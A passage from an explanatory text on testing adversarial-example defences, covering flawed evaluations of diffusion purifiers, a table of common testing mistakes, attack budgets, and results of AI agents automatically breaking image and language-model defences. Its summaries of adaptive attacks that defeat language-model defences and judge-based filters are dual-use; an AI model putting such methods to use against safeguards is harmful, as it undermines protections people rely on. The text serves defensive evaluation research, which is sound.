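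Some programs that test diffusion purifiers save memory by repeating each denoising step when they calculate the gradient. The gradient can be wrong if rounding gives the repeated step slightly different time settings from the original or, for some purifiers, if the noise differs. Other tests averaged over too few random draws or left out part of the purifier's calculation. Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% to 48.05%, while still purifying each final image only once.

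Testing a defence by purifying each image only once also overstates its robustness if an attacker can resubmit the image, as Wang, Fu and colleagues pointed out in *DiffHammer* (2024). If the purifier fails on an image 10% of the time, a single trial will probably count that image as safe, but the chance of at least one failure in ten independent attempts is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). When Kassis and colleagues counted an image as broken if any of ten purifications failed, DiffPure kept only 17.19% accuracy.

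The DiffHammer attack gives a cleaner measure of the gradient faults' effect. By the same worst-of-ten count, it left DiffPure with 22.66% accuracy using its original code and 10.16% using the corrected gradients. Kassis and colleagues argue that a standard attack with correct gradients makes specialised attacks like DiffHammer unnecessary. But on DiffPure, DiffHammer broke 18 more of the 256 images than their standard attack did. They attribute the difference to chance, which seems doubtful, although DiffHammer did slightly worse than the standard attack on GDMP.

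The largest correction was to a purifier called MimicDiffusion, whose accuracy fell from a reported 92.67% to 2.73%, but the second figure counts an image as broken if any of 128 purifications failed. By that count, a purifier that failed independently just 3% of the time on every image would lose about 98% of them. When the most common of the 128 answers decided the label, MimicDiffusion's accuracy was 25.78%, which better measures how far the faulty gradients had inflated its score.

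With majority voting, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues reduced this to 3.13% with broad, smooth changes, but they limited those changes by LPIPS instead of 8/255, so their attack reveals a serious weakness without refuting a claim of robustness at 8/255. In *TARO* (2026), two standard purifiers scored 0.0% under the same kind of attack, while the paper's own purifier was much more robust. That test averaged over 20 random draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128 on the same dataset, so the new purifier may do worse under a stronger version of the attack.

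Defences for language models have a similar record, and in 2025 most of a group of 12 failed against adaptive attackers.

### Diagnosing a weak test

The same mistakes recur across these cases, and most leave some trace in the results.

| Mistake | Visible symptom | Corrective test |
|---|---|---|
| Building attacks only on the undefended model | Near-perfect scores against attacks that ignore the defence | Search through the complete defended model |
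| Wrong objective | The attack's loss improves but few more images succeed, or a detector catches nearly all of them | Check that the best possible value of the loss would mean success, then try another objective |
| Faulty gradients | A transfer or black-box attack beats the white-box one, or the loss jumps about | Estimate slopes from small changes, replace the suspect part during the search, and try planted adversarial examples |
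| Too little computation | Accuracy is still falling at the last step, or changes from run to run | Add steps, restarts and random draws until accuracy levels off |
| One trial of a random defence | The same image gets different answers | Repeat the trial and state how many attempts the attacker has |
| Tuning the defence on the test attacks | High scores on those attacks and much lower ones on others | Hold out some attacks, fix the defence, then design a new attack |
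| Relying on one easy dataset | The defence works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Repeat the test on harder data |

The absence of symptoms is little proof that an evaluation was sound, as Popovic and colleagues' tests of a noisy network showed. Tramèr and colleagues also saw no clear warning sign in the published results for the noise-based detector.

If the designers change the defence after seeing the final attack's results, that attack has become part of development. They then need a new attack for the final test, just as a developer who tunes a model on test images needs new images.

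### How much effort is enough?

A tester can stop adding computation when it no longer lowers accuracy, as when Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from averaging more than 100 gradients per step. However, this shows only that one attack has reached its limit. Against k-Winners-Take-All, ten times as many PGD steps didn't produce a reliable attack, but a better estimate of the slope did.

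A better attack can take a lot of computation. The attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All used 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps, or about two million runs of the model per image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues against limiting a white-box attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. A limit makes more sense for an attacker who has to query somebody else's system and may be charged for each query or blocked.

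Comparing a defence with an adversarially trained model can save work. Once an attack has pushed the defence's accuracy below what adversarial training achieves on its own, there is little reason to keep attacking it to find the exact figure. A defence that still scores higher deserves further attacks, ideally by people who didn't design it.

Different attackers can also find different failures. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested language models that act as agents. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% when the attacker could adapt over 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they had three times as many attempts.

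### Specific attacks and comparable scores

Defences are hard to rank when each is tested with an attack designed for it. If one researcher spends an afternoon attacking defence A and another spends a month on defence B, B may score lower only because it was attacked for longer. A fixed package such as AutoAttack is easy to run and tests every model the same way, but it makes defences that happen to disrupt its attacks look stronger than they are.

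*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why defences are easier to compare for images than for language models. An image attack has a definite goal, a budget such as 8/255 and a score that anyone can calculate. Even this narrow problem remains largely unsolved. With a language model, people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, an attacker can usually write anything, and the company may change the model without notice. A second language model often judges the answers, and a defence that uses a similar judge as its filter can score almost perfectly without being safe.

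Rando and colleagues want researchers to say whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding. A single convincing attack can be valuable for security work even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formal problems that allow proper comparison.

For image defences, a tester can meet both demands by running a fixed set of attacks on every model, then running an attack designed for the specific defence on any that appears to be an improvement. Rankings can use the score from the fixed set, but a claim of robustness should be based on the lower of the two scores.

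Automated screening can help decide where to spend testing effort. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a system that first scores models by how well their internal features separate the classes, which is about 30 times faster than a full test. Its rankings agreed with AutoAttack's at a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, meaning that both ordered about 90% of model pairs the same way. But agreement with AutoAttack does little to help find defences that AutoAttack misjudges.

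### Can AI systems write the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. AI systems can now do at least part of the work. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave language-model agents 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent broke a defence if its altered images cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. The table gives the percentage of defences broken, including results from a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*.

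| System | Simplified defences | Published defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Several agents combined | 87 | 37 |

Many of the agents' failures had more to do with messy research code than with strong defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences running in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. None of the models in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of the TensorFlow library. An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, but an attempt is a cheap first check, at about $0.50 to $4 per defence.

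These results date from 2025, and newer models can probably do considerably better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed more than 30 existing methods under a fixed computing budget. The automated attack in *AutoDojo* (2026) beat four earlier adaptive attacks on nearly every language-model defence tested, when each attack was given the same number of attempts. It succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time against one of the stronger defences. If agents become as good at attacking image defences, testers could tailor attacks to each defence and still compare the defences fairly, by giving the same agent the same budget for each one.
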